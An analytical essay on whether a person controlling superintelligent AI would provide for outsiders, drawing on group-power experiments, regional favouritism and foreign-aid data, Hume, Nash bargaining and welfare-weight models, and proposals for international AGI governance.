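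The dispute is partly about words, since both sides accept that people who rate a group as less evolved tend to support harsher treatment of it. If Over is right, a controller could fully recognise a people's humanity and still hate them for what they had supposedly done. She warns that asking a hostile majority to reflect on a group's humanity could backfire by making them dwell on its supposed malice. Someone pleading with a controller for a hated people would then do better to disprove the accusations against that people than to insist that they were human.

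## What rulers and governments have done for outsiders

Presidents and governments can decide where the members of a group live, and economists have measured some of the results of such decisions. Most people who answer researchers' questions have no power over the groups they judge. A Hungarian who moves a slider to rate the Roma as less evolved, for example, does not decide where Roma families live. Psychologists have given people small amounts of power in the laboratory to see what difference it makes.

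### Unequal power in the laboratory

Tajfel's teenagers all had an equal say in how the money was divided, which is rarely true of real groups. Psychologists who study groups usually define power as a group's control over its own fate and the fate of other groups, a definition from 1972 that Brauer and Bourhis (2006) follow in *Social power*.

Sachdev and Bourhis (1985), in *Social categorization and power differentials in group relations*, used Tajfel's method but gave the arbitrary groups different amounts of power to isolate its effect. A McMaster University thesis from the same line of research, *Power and Status in Majority–Minority Relations*, reports that in several such experiments, people whose group had little or no power stopped favouring it when they divided rewards, although they remained prejudiced in its favour. Members discriminated more as their group's power rose. Higher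 status had a similar effect, and both effects were stronger in minority groups.

In a later experiment, reported in *Power and status differentials in minority and majority group relations*, Sachdev and Bourhis (1991) assigned 160 people to groups that had high or low status, were dominant or subordinate, and were larger or smaller than the other group. Power best predicted how people treated the other group, while status best predicted how strongly they identified with their own.

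These results make a history of treating outsiders fairly a weaker reason to trust a controller. The powerless participants treated both groups alike, but they liked the other group no more than the powerful participants did. They may have seen no point in discriminating when their choices had little effect, and someone who has never had much power could have a record of fairness for the same reason. A controller and a few colleagues would also be a tiny group with complete power and very high status, the combination that produced the most discrimination in these experiments. However, the rewards were small and the groups were meaningless, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

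### Presidents and the places they come from

China paid for a smart new school in Yoni, the home town of Ernest Bai Koroma, then president of Sierra Leone. Fuchs, Dreher and colleagues (2015) mention the school and concede that its location could be a coincidence. Economists test whether leaders generally favour their home regions by comparing what a region receives while someone born there is in power with what it receives at other times.

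In *Regional Favoritism* (2014), Hodler and Raschky used satellite images of the Earth at night to study whether leaders favor their home regions. Brighter lights usually mean more economic activity, and governments can't easily falsify them. The study covered 38,427 regions in 126 countries between 1992 and 2009. In a summary, *Regional Favouritism across the World* (2014), they report that a region's lights are about 4% brighter, and its output about 1% higher, while someone born there leads the country. The effect was greatest in countries with weak political institutions and poorly educated citizens, and it seemed to fade once the leader left office. Enforced term limits also appeared to be an important restraint, according to a Monash University press release, *Night-time brilliance lights up political patronage* (2014).

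Hodler and Raschky later repeated the test with Christian Düben, using new satellite data and many more countries and years, and found the same effect (*Regional Favoritism: New Data, Larger Sample, Same Pattern*). *Ethnic favoritism* applied the method to the homelands of leaders' ethnic groups, and an early version put the extra brightness at around 10%. These homelands were not unusually bright in the years before their leaders took office, so the extra light seems to come from holding office rather than from whatever helped the group win it.

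One per cent of output is not much, and people in other regions may barely notice the loss. Roads in Kenya are a starker example. Colonial officials drew the borders so that a single ethnic group dominates most Kenyan districts, which let Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Democracy*, track which groups got roads between 1963 and 2011. Districts that shared the president's ethnicity received twice as much spending on roads and five times the length of new paved road.

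This favouritism disappeared when Kenya was a democracy. Jomo Kenyatta began as an elected leader and moved the country to one-party rule in 1969. Daniel arap Moi inherited that system and had to accept rival parties in the early 1990s. Burgess and colleagues could therefore compare each president with and without serious competition. Presumably neither man's moral outlook changed when the rules did, yet farmers from other ethnic groups got their roads only when the president had to compete for power.

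Leaders can also steer aid from other countries toward their home regions. *African leaders and the geography of China's foreign assistance* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,650 Chinese projects at 2,969 places in Africa from 2000 to 2012, along with the birthplaces of 117 leaders. A leader's birth region received substantially more Chinese money while the leader was in power. The bias was greatest shortly before elections and where elections were close. World Bank projects showed no such pattern, which suggests that donors can prevent it by keeping more control over where their money goes.

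### What governments give to foreigners

Citizens can vote, strike or riot if their president neglects them, but foreigners have almost no power over him. The aid that rich countries send abroad is therefore closer to what a controller would give outsiders.

Thirty-four donor countries gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, according to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). That was 0.26% of their combined national income, down from 0.34% the year before. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1%, the largest drop on record, although the donors' economies grew by about 1.7%. About an eighth of the 2025 total went to supporting refugees inside the donor countries.

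Generosity varies a good deal between countries. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. In 2025 Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%) gave more than that, and the other thirty did not.

In the 60-country survey, people split an imaginary $1,000 between a foreigner and a compatriot and gave the foreigner about $375, far more than the $2.60 that governments give. The comparison is imperfect because people in the survey couldn't keep any of the money, and the two recipients were equally well off. Governments can keep the money, and most keep nearly all of it, even though the foreigners are far poorer than the taxpayers.

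Much of the aid governments give goes to people who matter to them for other reasons. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including payments from European Union institutions, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Ukraine's total overstates what donors gave, because $20.4 billion of it came as loans whose gift value the OECD puts at $2.4 billion. Counting only the gift value of those loans, Ukraine received about $27 billion. That is roughly the same as the least developed countries received, though they have more than a billion people and Ukraine has fewer than 40 million. Ukrainians were in great danger and needed help, but they were also Europeans under attack by a country that most donors regard as a threat.

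The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall another 6.9% in 2026, and that aid given directly to sub-Saharan Africa will fall 11.6%. Spending on malaria control could be as much as 59.6% lower in 2026 than in 2024.

### The closure of USAID

The United States accounted for three quarters of the fall in 2025. On 20 January, President Trump's new administration suspended most foreign aid. On 10 March it said it was cancelling 83% of the programmes run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and the agency closed on 1 July. Total American aid fell by 56.9%, or nearly $40 billion, which is a little over $110 per American.

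The most widely quoted estimate of the consequences comes from Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, published in *The Lancet*. They compared USAID spending per person with death rates in 133 low- and middle-income countries from 2001 to 2021, adjusting for income, health spending, sanitation, the number of doctors and other factors. High funding went with a 15% lower death rate, which they took to mean that USAID had prevented about 92 million deaths. They then simulated what would happen if funding stayed at its 2023 level, and if it fell by 83% in 2025 and stopped altogether from 2026. The simulation with cuts had 14.1 million more deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five.

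*Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the figure of 92 million is impossibly high. If the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, about 79 million more people would have died over the period, so USAID would have had to prevent more deaths than all other causes of progress combined. A writer at The Argument replied that the world's population was ageing, so even a steady death rate was an achievement. Reason accepted part of this and raised its total to 160 million deaths averted, of which USAID would still account for 58%.

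*Reason* also cites a 2026 study by the same research group that linked aid from all donors to a 23% lower death rate. That is hard to reconcile with the 15% linked to a single agency that provided about a sixth of the aid. The two studies cover different sets of countries, but *Reason* is probably right that this does not fully explain the discrepancy. *Reason* goes too far in saying that the *Lancet* team only matched two trends, since the researchers compared countries with different levels of funding and checked their model against deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect. But countries that attract more aid may differ from others in ways the model misses, and the estimate of 92 million is probably much too high.

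Other researchers have multiplied the money each programme lost by the number of lives such programmes usually save per dollar. The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank in Washington, and forecasters writing for the magazine Asterisk have each made estimates this way, and Brooke Nichols of Boston University keeps a running count.

| Estimate | What it covers | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
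| Cavalcanti and colleagues | End of USAID funding, up to 2030 | 14.1 million (8.5 to 19.7 million) |
| Same research group, 2026 | All donors cutting aid by about 11% a year, up to 2030 | 9.4 million |
| Center for Global Development | Fall in American spending, one year | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Center for Global Development | Fall in American commitments to future spending, one year | 670,000 to 1.6 million |
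| Boston University tracker | End of USAID, one year | 781,000 |
| Asterisk | American cuts, one year | 483,000 to 1.14 million |

None of these estimates is a count of deaths. Few poor countries publish mortality figures quickly, and complete data for the poorest will take a couple more years. Reason found that Egypt, a large recipient of American aid, recorded 46,365 deaths in May 2025, fewer than in May 2024. That is well below the roughly 58,000 that Reason says the *Lancet* model would predict. But this is one month in a country far from the poorest, and some of the aid money was still being spent. The bottom-up estimates are closer to one another than to the *Lancet* figure, and the most believable range is several hundred thousand deaths a year.

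Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told Congress in May 2025, "No children are dying on my watch." Elon Musk, who oversaw the shutdown of USAID, challenged critics to give a single name. NPR's *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (2026) names several, including Abdullahi Ibrahim, who died of an asthma attack and whose father is sure that American help would have saved him.

Both men denied that any foreign children had died from the cuts, and neither said that such deaths don't matter. That suggests they recognised a norm against letting foreign children die, or at least knew that the public did. The administration had also said it wanted to protect lifesaving programmes while it cut waste. Asterisk's forecasters expected HIV programmes to keep around 70% of their funding, but nutrition programmes only 40%. A controller would not have to answer to Congress or rebut journalists,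 and might not look for the names of the dead.

### How little a foreigner seems to count

In May 2002 the rock star Bono and the American treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, toured Africa together and disagreed in public at every stop. Bono wanted much more aid, while O'Neill thought that waste and corruption had swallowed a lot of what rich countries had already sent. Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005, calculated how strongly one or other of them would have to be right to explain how little the United States gave. Their method has four steps:

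1. For each of 118 countries, they work out the tax rate and cash grant that a government would choose if it wanted a fairer distribution of income but knew that high taxes discourage work.
2. They do the same for an imaginary world government that counts everyone equally. It taxes income at 62% and pays every person $3,112 a year. The average American sends $16,432 abroad.
3. They compare this with what the United States really gave in 1998, which was $33 per American.
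4. They calculate how little the United States would have to value foreigners for that amount to be the right one.

For the last step they assume that a government gives until its last dollar of aid does as much good, in its own eyes, as its last dollar spent at home:

value of a dollar at home = *b* × (1 − *a*) × value of a dollar abroad

Here *b* is the weight a government gives outsiders and *a* is the share of aid lost on the way. In the model, a dollar does about 2,000 times as much good in Ethiopia as in the United States. A government that still keeps the dollar at home must think that *b* × (1 − *a*) is no more than 1/2000.

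| Country | Implied weight (American = 1) |
|---|---|
| France | 0.82 |
| Poland | 0.08 |
| Peru | 0.03 |
| India | 0.0035 |
| Ethiopia | 0.0005 |
| Average foreigner | 0.16 |

A dollar would do more good in a poorer country, so the same failure to send it implies a lower weight for the people there. The table therefore does not show that Americans like the French better than Ethiopians.

Kopczuk and colleagues stress that they can calculate only the product of *b*, the weight a government gives foreigners, and (1 − *a*), the share of aid that reaches them. If the United States gave Ethiopians the same weight as Americans, it would have to believe that 99.95% of its aid never arrived. If it believed that 5% arrived, the weight would be 0.01. They prefer to present the figures as a measure of how wasteful a fair-minded government would have to think aid is.

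Some aid certainly never reaches the people it is meant for. In the Monash press release, Paul Raschky warned that authoritarian leaders mainly use it for themselves, their families and clans and others in their strongholds, and the Chinese projects in presidents' birthplaces are a mild example. But the Center for Global Development reviewed American-style programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria and found that, even at the high end, they save a life for between $2,000 and $5,000, about the same as the best charities. A government that wanted to help could fund such programmes, so waste can't explain a failure to do so, though a mistaken belief that the money would be wasted might.

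The numbers also depend heavily on how strongly a government is assumed to prefer equality. Across the range that Kopczuk and colleagues tried, the weight on an Indian runs from 0.0235 down to 0.0001. The United States may care less about equality, even among Americans, than their main case assumes, which would put the true weight nearer the top of that range. Each donor may also give less because it hopes the others will pay. But Kopczuk and colleagues cite research showing that political and strategic interests decide where aid goes much more than need does, so part of even the $33 had little to do with the recipients' welfare. The weight was plainly low, but the exact figure of 1/2000 deserves little confidence.

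### A ruler who needs no supporters

A defender of the trusting argument can object that all these rulers needed supporters. An autocrat rewards his own region because it supplies his soldiers and officials, and an elected government spends on people with votes. A controller with AI workers and AI police would need no supporters, and so would have no political reason to favour anyone.

The objection weakens the evidence from studies of rulers' spending. Chinese money flowed to birthplaces most strongly around elections, which looks more like politics than affection. Kenya's presidents may have built roads for their own ethnic group in order to survive. But politics does not explain all of the night-light study's findings. An average country has about 300 regions, and a leader's birth region holds on average only a few people in every thousand, usually too few to keep anyone in office. Some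 leaders probably just cared about the place they came from, or about relatives and friends who still lived there.

Rulers have also protected outsiders out of political need. Kenyan presidents stopped neglecting other ethnic groups when they had to compete for power. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, one of history's most expensive acts of help to foreigners, saved Africans whom many Britons despised. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, roughly seven times the share that rich countries now give in aid. They attribute the campaign partly to the abolitionists' position in Parliament, where governments of both parties needed their votes. A controller who did not need anyone's votes could have ignored the abolitionists.

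The objection applies least to the laboratory experiments. Anonymous students with power over a worthless reward had no office to lose, and they still discriminated more as their power grew. The objection applies to the aid figures only in part. Foreigners already have no hold over the governments that decide how much to give them, and a controller would not change that. But some of the reasons governments give so little would not apply to a controller. No taxpayer would have to pay, and a superintelligence could find out which aid works and stop officials from stealing it. If O'Neill was right about why rich countries give so little, poor foreigners could be much better off under a controller. If the true reason is that rich countries give foreigners' welfare a weight near zero, these changes would make no difference. One cut in aid saved only a little over $110 a year per American, so it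 gives no reason to think that low cost alone makes people generous.

The best case for optimism is the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR, which George W. Bush launched in 2003. It has put more than $100 billion into fighting HIV, mostly in Africa. Its patients could not vote for Bush or threaten him, and neighbours shunned many of them for having the disease. Cavalcanti and colleagues associate USAID's funding, much of which went through PEPFAR, with 25.5 million fewer deaths from AIDS over two decades. Even if that estimate is several times too high, PEPFAR is one of the largest gifts any government has made to foreigners. Religious and medical campaigners supported Bush, but he did not need the programme to stay in power, so the objection does not undermine this evidence. A controller who felt as Bush did about AIDS would save a great many outsiders.

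PEPFAR cost about $15 a year per American, so it shows what a rich country will do when helping is cheap and a leader cares. It also shows how much that help depends on leaders continuing to care. People with HIV have to take their drugs for the rest of their lives, and in 2025 a new administration interrupted the supply within weeks of taking office.

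## What a controller with limited concern would do for outsiders

PEPFAR's patients had no way to make an American president keep supplying their drugs. Under a controller, every population outside the in-group would be in that position, because nobody would need its work or fear its weapons. Norms of reciprocity and fairness protect people partly because each side can help or hurt the other, so these norms would protect outsiders much less if they could do neither.

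### Reciprocity with people who have nothing to offer

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that we would owe gentleness, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist us. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and "our compassion and kindness" would be their only protection. In his view, rules of justice are useful because breaking them causes trouble, and robbing someone who can't respond causes none.

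The same goes for returning favours, because the controller would need none from outsiders. A conscientious controller might still feel indebted for past help, since Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and German companies are essential to making advanced chips, and AI systems learned from text that people all over the world wrote. But nobody could make the controller acknowledge such a debt, and a debt to a whole population is easy to overlook.

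People who believe in repaying injuries can do it more easily when their enemy is helpless. A controller with complete power would therefore lose most of the reciprocity-based reasons to reward outsiders but keep all the reasons to punish them, which would endanger any rival population blamed for a past war.

Hume thought that Europeans had treated native Americans much as if they were his imaginary creatures. Their superiority tempted them to think the Indians were just as helpless, and they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity", ignoring even the duty to be gentle. The Europeans were mistaken about how helpless the Indians were, but a controller of superintelligence would be correct in thinking that outsiders were helpless.

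Hume was more optimistic about women, who he thought could usually win over enough men to share in the rights of society. He exaggerated, since a British wife in 1751 owned very little in her own name. Still, a population with cousins, spouses and old friends in the controller's circle would probably do better than one with none.

### Fairness when one side can take almost everything

Some people think fairness means equal shares, and a controller who agreed would have good reason to provide for outsiders. Others think it is a bargain that both sides have reason to accept. This second view is closer to Curry's theory, in which shares depend on each side's bargaining power.

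In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out what a reasonable bargain between two sides would be. Each side has a fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If both fallbacks are zero, the two sides split 100 units equally.

Now suppose the controller could seize 95 of the 100 units by force, and the fighting would destroy the other 5, leaving the outsiders with none. If a deal gives the controller *x* units, the controller gains *x* − 95 and the outsiders gain 100 − *x*. The product (*x* − 95)(100 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 97.5. The outsiders get the other 2.5 units, half of what the fighting would have destroyed.

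The outsiders get even that much only because the controller would still lose something in a fight. If a better army cut that loss to 0.1 units, the outsiders' share would fall to 0.05, and if the controller could take everything without loss, they would get nothing. A controller who thought of fairness this way could sincerely believe that outcome was fair.

Outsiders would get even less if they were desperate. The figure of 2.5 assumes that every unit is worth the same to whoever receives it. Suppose instead that both sides care about proportional gains, so that doubling a tiny share matters as much as doubling a large one, and that the outsiders would have a hundredth of a unit without a deal. The Nash solution then gives them only about 0.9 units, because people close to ruin will accept almost any offer.

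### Care as a number

The remaining norm is care, and we can estimate how much outsiders would receive from the weight on them, *w*, and an assumption about how quickly extra money loses value to the person who gets it. Hume observed that inequality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich. Economists often represent this with *logarithmic utility*, in which each doubling of someone's income adds the same amount to their welfare.

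Suppose a controller has 1 billion insiders and 7 billion outsiders to provide for, and divides the world's yearly output so as to make this total as large as possible:

sum of log(income) over insiders + *w* × sum of log(income) over outsiders

With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds 1/*y* to the welfare of someone with an income of *y*. The controller keeps moving money between the groups until a dollar does equal good, by the controller's own standard, wherever it goes:

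1 / (insider's income) = *w* / (outsider's income)

Each outsider therefore gets *w* times an insider's income. If *w* is 0.01, the 7 billion outsiders together receive as much as 70 million insiders. With an output of $1,070 trillion a year, each insider then gets $1,000,000 and each outsider gets $10,000.

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts world output this year of about $126 trillion at market exchange rates, or $223 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The world in the example is about eight and a half times as rich as today's by the first measure and nearly five times as rich by the second. But output per person today is about $15,000 at market rates and $27,000 after the adjustment, so the average outsider would have less than the average person has now, though still more than most people in the poorest countries.

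The answer depends heavily on how quickly we assume extra money loses value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use a figure of 1.4 for this, where logarithmic utility corresponds to 1. If that figure is *η*, an outsider gets *w* to the power 1/*η* times an insider's income. The table shows an outsider's yearly income for the same total output.

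| How quickly money loses value (*η*) | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.01 | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $97,000 | $107 | $0 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | $119,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 1.4 (American guidelines) | $124,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $127,000 | $63,000 | $0 |

If the controller gives outsiders a weight of 0.5, they do very well whichever curve is right. At 0.01, the curve determines whether they are wealthy or starve. At zero, the controller gives them nothing, however rich the insiders become.

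A small in-group would be better for outsiders than a large one if the controller gave outsiders the same weight. With logarithmic utility, a weight of 0.01 and 10 million insiders instead of 1 billion, each insider would get $11.9 million and each outsider about $119,000. Insiders would have so much that even slight concern for outsiders would outweigh the benefit of giving insiders more.

### From a $100 split to a weight

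The same formula converts a survey answer into a weight. With logarithmic utility, *w* is the outsider's share of the $100 divided by the insider's. The average American split of $62 and $38 implies a weight of 0.61, which would give each outsider in the example about $124,000 a year. Giving the more distant person $20 implies a weight of 0.25, which would still give each outsider about $97,000. On this evidence, most ordinary controllers would make outsiders rich, and the main danger would be a controller like the 6% of people in the 60-country survey who gave the closer person everything.

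The conversion treats the $100 as all the money the two people have. If each already had $50,000, an extra $100 would benefit either of them almost equally, so someone who valued the outsider at 0.61 should give the whole sum to the insider. Hardly anyone answers that way. People probably follow a rule of thumb for sharing a gift, and they may not apply it when dividing the world's resources.

Aid budgets imply far lower weights. At the weight of 0.0005 that Kopczuk and colleagues calculated for Ethiopians, an outsider in the example would get about $530 a year, or $1.50 a day. Governments may be a better guide than the surveys in one respect, because a government, like a controller, can keep the money. The plausible range for *w* is therefore very wide, and the trusting argument works only if *w* is well above the bottom of that range.

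### Whether a little concern is enough

Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence) argues that a controller who places even a small positive weight on outsiders' welfare would treat them well. Herd says that most people place some value on the welfare of strangers but give them little because giving is costly, whereas a controller could make everyone richer than a king by telling a superintelligence to do it. He puts the probability of good or very good results under a single controller at 90% to 99%, and of very bad ones at 1% to 10%. He stresses that he is unsure of these numbers and that few people have analysed the question.

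His historical example is Russian serfdom, where he says few nobles were sadists and most exploited their serfs mainly because freeing them would have made the nobles poor. He says he learned this history by asking AI models, so the example illustrates his argument more than it supports it. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises a similar hope that, in a rich enough future, a tiny amount of redistribution and private charity might let even the poor "live like kings".

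The weight model supports this hope up to a point, because outsiders' incomes grow in proportion to everyone else's. With a weight of 0.01 and logarithmic utility, outsiders would reach today's average of $27,000 once world output was about thirteen times today's. If the economy doubled every year, that would take less than four years. After ten more doublings, each outsider would have about $27 million a year.

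The model leaves out everything the controller might want besides other people's welfare. Herd expects controllers to set aside a lot for "pet projects". If such projects took 99% of output, the outsider's $10,000 would become $100. Space projects needn't take that much, since MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to send small probes to 10 billion galaxies is less than a minute of the Sun's output. But a controller who wanted to build things once the probes arrived, or to build as fast as possible before they left, could always use more resources.

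The number of insiders may also grow. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it, debating Herd in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey*, points out that a ruler with resources to spare could create new favourites. If the number of insiders rose from 1 billion to 100 billion while output stayed at $1.07 quadrillion and the weight given to outsiders did not change, each outsider's income would fall from $10,000 to $107.

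In the discussion that followed, cousin_it argued that if people were good enough by nature, there would not be so much easily preventable homelessness today. Herd answers that even a small share of a vastly richer economy would be enormous. Giving would indeed cost a controller less than it costs a taxpayer, but housing everyone is already cheap for a rich country, so cost can't be the only reason for neglect.

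### What growth cannot multiply

In the *Enquiry*, Hume remarks that some countries may have property in water and none in land, because land is plentiful there and water is scarce. Even amid plenty, people go on disputing property in whatever remains scarce.

Land would remain scarce even as the economy grew. If the controller divided the world's land by the same rule as its income, with a weight of 0.01 for outsiders, the 7 billion outsiders would get about 6.5% of it, an area slightly larger than Brazil if Antarctica is excluded. A controller probably wouldn't move billions of people to match these shares, but whenever insiders and outsiders wanted the same land, an insider's wish would count a hundred times as much.

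Industry might eventually move off Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Earth intercepts only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so most energy lies in places where nobody lives. Once industry moved, there would be less pressure on farmland, but the move would not relieve the pressure on a holy city that two religions claim.

Cousin_it points out that King Leopold II was good to Belgians but horrible to the Congolese, and that the early United States treated Native Americans terribly even though it did not need their labour. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber and the Americans wanted land, and that a controller could get resources without mistreating anyone. He is probably right about rubber, which a superintelligence could make in a factory, but it could not make land that way.

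Status is also scarce, because one group can rank higher only if another ranks lower. A commenter on the debate observed that many people are already safe and healthy but still worry about what others think of them. Herd grants that competition for status could continue, but thinks the simplest way for a ruler to win admiration would be to improve people's lives. That would work for a controller who wanted outsiders' good opinion, but one who wanted insiders to stay ahead would have a reason to keep outsiders poor, like the minority of students who gave up money for white organisations to preserve those organisations' lead.

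Two peoples also can't both have the final say over what their children learn. Cousin_it suggests that a ruler with strong religious or ideological views might impose them on everyone out of kindness, for example by putting gay people through conversion therapy. Herd lists the erasure of cultures among the risks and says it would be better than extinction. But according to the trusting argument, people could mostly carry on their own way of life. A ruler might still forbid a stigmatized minority to do so, even if each member had $10,000 or $10 million a year.

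### Fear and ill will

A controller who wishes a rival population no harm may still fear it. Suppose the rival has 1.4 billion people and the controller gives each of their lives 0.01 of the weight of an insider's, so that together they count as much as 14 million insiders. If the controller saw a 2% chance that the rival would someday kill all 1 billion insiders, the expected loss would be 20 million insiders. A controller who only added up weighted lives would rather kill the whole rival population than run that risk.

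Very few people reason so coldly, and a controller with a superintelligence would have gentler options, such as disarming the rival, closing its laboratories and watching its scientists. The same arithmetic justifies those measures even when the risk is much smaller, and even if they left the rival's people confined and without a government of their own. Herd expects the leader in AI to sabotage competing projects. Fear could also lead a controller to withhold the goods that growth is supposed to provide, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make dangerous germs. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that countries become less likely to go to war as incomes rise, so a far-sighted controller might want a former enemy to be rich.

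If a controller places negative weight on the welfare of some group of outsiders, abundance puts that group in danger. While insiders are poor, persecuting the group takes money that insiders need. As insiders become rich, each extra dollar benefits them less, so spending it on persecution sacrifices less of their welfare. Growth would make a controller with slight goodwill toward outsiders generous for the same reason.

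Herd's estimate of 1% to 10% is mostly about truly horrible people, such as sadists, taking control. A controller who wishes most people well but loathes one group is much more ordinary. Of such grudges, Herd says "the average will still probably be really good", but a good average would not help the group that the controller loathes. He also doubts that anyone could hold a grudge for centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of hatred that lasted that long, the false belief that Jews killed Christians to use their blood in rituals, although each generation had to pass it on to the next. Nobody knows how long a single person could keep hating a group if nobody challenged them.

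### Advice from an impartial AI

One proposed remedy is for superintelligent systems to give the controller honest and impartial advice. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Later work suggested that people were persuaded mostly by relevant facts. This is promising for stigmatized populations if Over is right that people often persecute a group because of what they believe it has done.

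But a controller would have to want such an adviser. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials can already listen to impartial experts, yet officials choose advisers largely for acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. AI advisers could likewise confirm whatever the user already thinks. Cousin_it expects rulers to insist on this, and cites the American government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not restrict the government's use of its AI.

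Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its user only on request. We usually deceive ourselves without noticing, but a controller who had told an AI to soften the truth would remember doing so. That might trouble some people's consciences, but others would presumably get used to it, as people get used to having an assistant screen their calls.

Facts alone might not change how much weight a controller gives outsiders. Someone who knew exactly how many people would die of cholera and preferred the festival would not be making a factual mistake. Philosophers still disagree about whether limited concern is a mistake at all.

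An AI that could refuse the controller would protect outsiders better than one that could only advise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones. Similarly, an AI that refused to starve or expel people would protect outsiders however the controller felt about them. It would also leave the controller without complete control. Someone would have to build in the refusal before anyone could remove it, and make sure that later retraining couldn't undo it.

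### Promises made before anyone has won

People who don't yet know who will win have a selfish reason to protect the loser. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with the United States and China. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all useful work.) Each country starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. If the two agreed in advance to take 5,000 units each, both would get fifty times that amount.

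The incentive to make a deal disappears as the winner becomes clear. In the example, an even split appeals to both sides only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. The incentive also depends on leaders disliking risk. A leader who valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to make the deal.

A country about to control everything would have little reason to keep its promise, because sanctions and a bad reputation could no longer hurt it. Forethought's best idea is for both countries to grow at the same pace while each keeps some means of disabling the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did something similar in the Cold War by limiting defences against nuclear weapons. Forethought also suggests AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the country that built them, though it accepts that such mechanisms would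 be largely untested.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* says that deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit instead of bargaining power. That holds for evenly matched countries, but Peru has no chance of controlling a superintelligence. It would welcome anything above its single unit, and neither the United States nor China would gain by insuring against a Peruvian victory. An agreement between those two countries would cover fewer than 2 billion people, and the other 6.5 billion would depend on one or both of them choosing to include everyone else.

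Such promises would help rivals most, which is valuable because rivals have the most to fear from attack. They would do nothing for a despised minority within either country. A treaty also binds a government, and an executive who had seized power from that government would have made no promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related point about domestic politics. Almost every American would agree today that no tiny group should control the government, but once it becomes clear who might gain control, those people will resist any limits.

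### Sharing control between countries

The remaining remedy is to prevent any one person or country from controlling a superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The new organisation's founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

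- Votes would follow ownership, with 52% for the United States and 15% for the other founders together.
- A simple majority would settle most questions. The most important, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- The project's data centres would be spread over the founding countries, half of them in the United States, and every founder's leaders would have a switch that could shut them down.
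- Countries outside the project that stopped training the most advanced models would get cheap access to the AI, a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10% of ownership set aside for countries in good standing.

The author admits that this is "unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to a single country making every decision. The nine founding countries have about a tenth of the world's population. With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone, and nothing important could pass without its support.

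The plan would still give outsiders more than many controllers would. If the project's profits were as large as the whole output in the earlier example, a very generous assumption, a tenth of them would come to about $15,000 for each of 7 billion outsiders. That is 1.5 times what they would get from a controller with a weight of 0.01, and they would get it as owners, without depending on anyone's kindness. But countries that kept building their own advanced AI would lose this share, and rivals are the most likely to do that. Forethought argues elsewhere that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it, which is why it wants countries outside the project to get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

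A say in government can matter more than wealth. Cousin_it points out that famines killed many millions of Indians under British rule and that such famines ended with independence. India was still very poor, but its people could now vote out their government. Other things changed too, and India has had severe food shortages since.

Herd objects to giving many people their own powerful AI, since the most ruthless might use it first. He objects less to joint control of a single system. He thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and much better still if it took direction from the public. In the weight model, dividing resources can help outsiders. Suppose ten people each control a tenth of the world's output of $1.07 quadrillion, and nine of them give outsiders nothing. If the tenth spends their whole share on the 7 billion outsiders, each outsider gets about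 $15,000, which is more than they would get from a single controller with all the output and a weight of 0.01. If the ten instead voted on how to use the resources, the nine would win and outsiders would get nothing.

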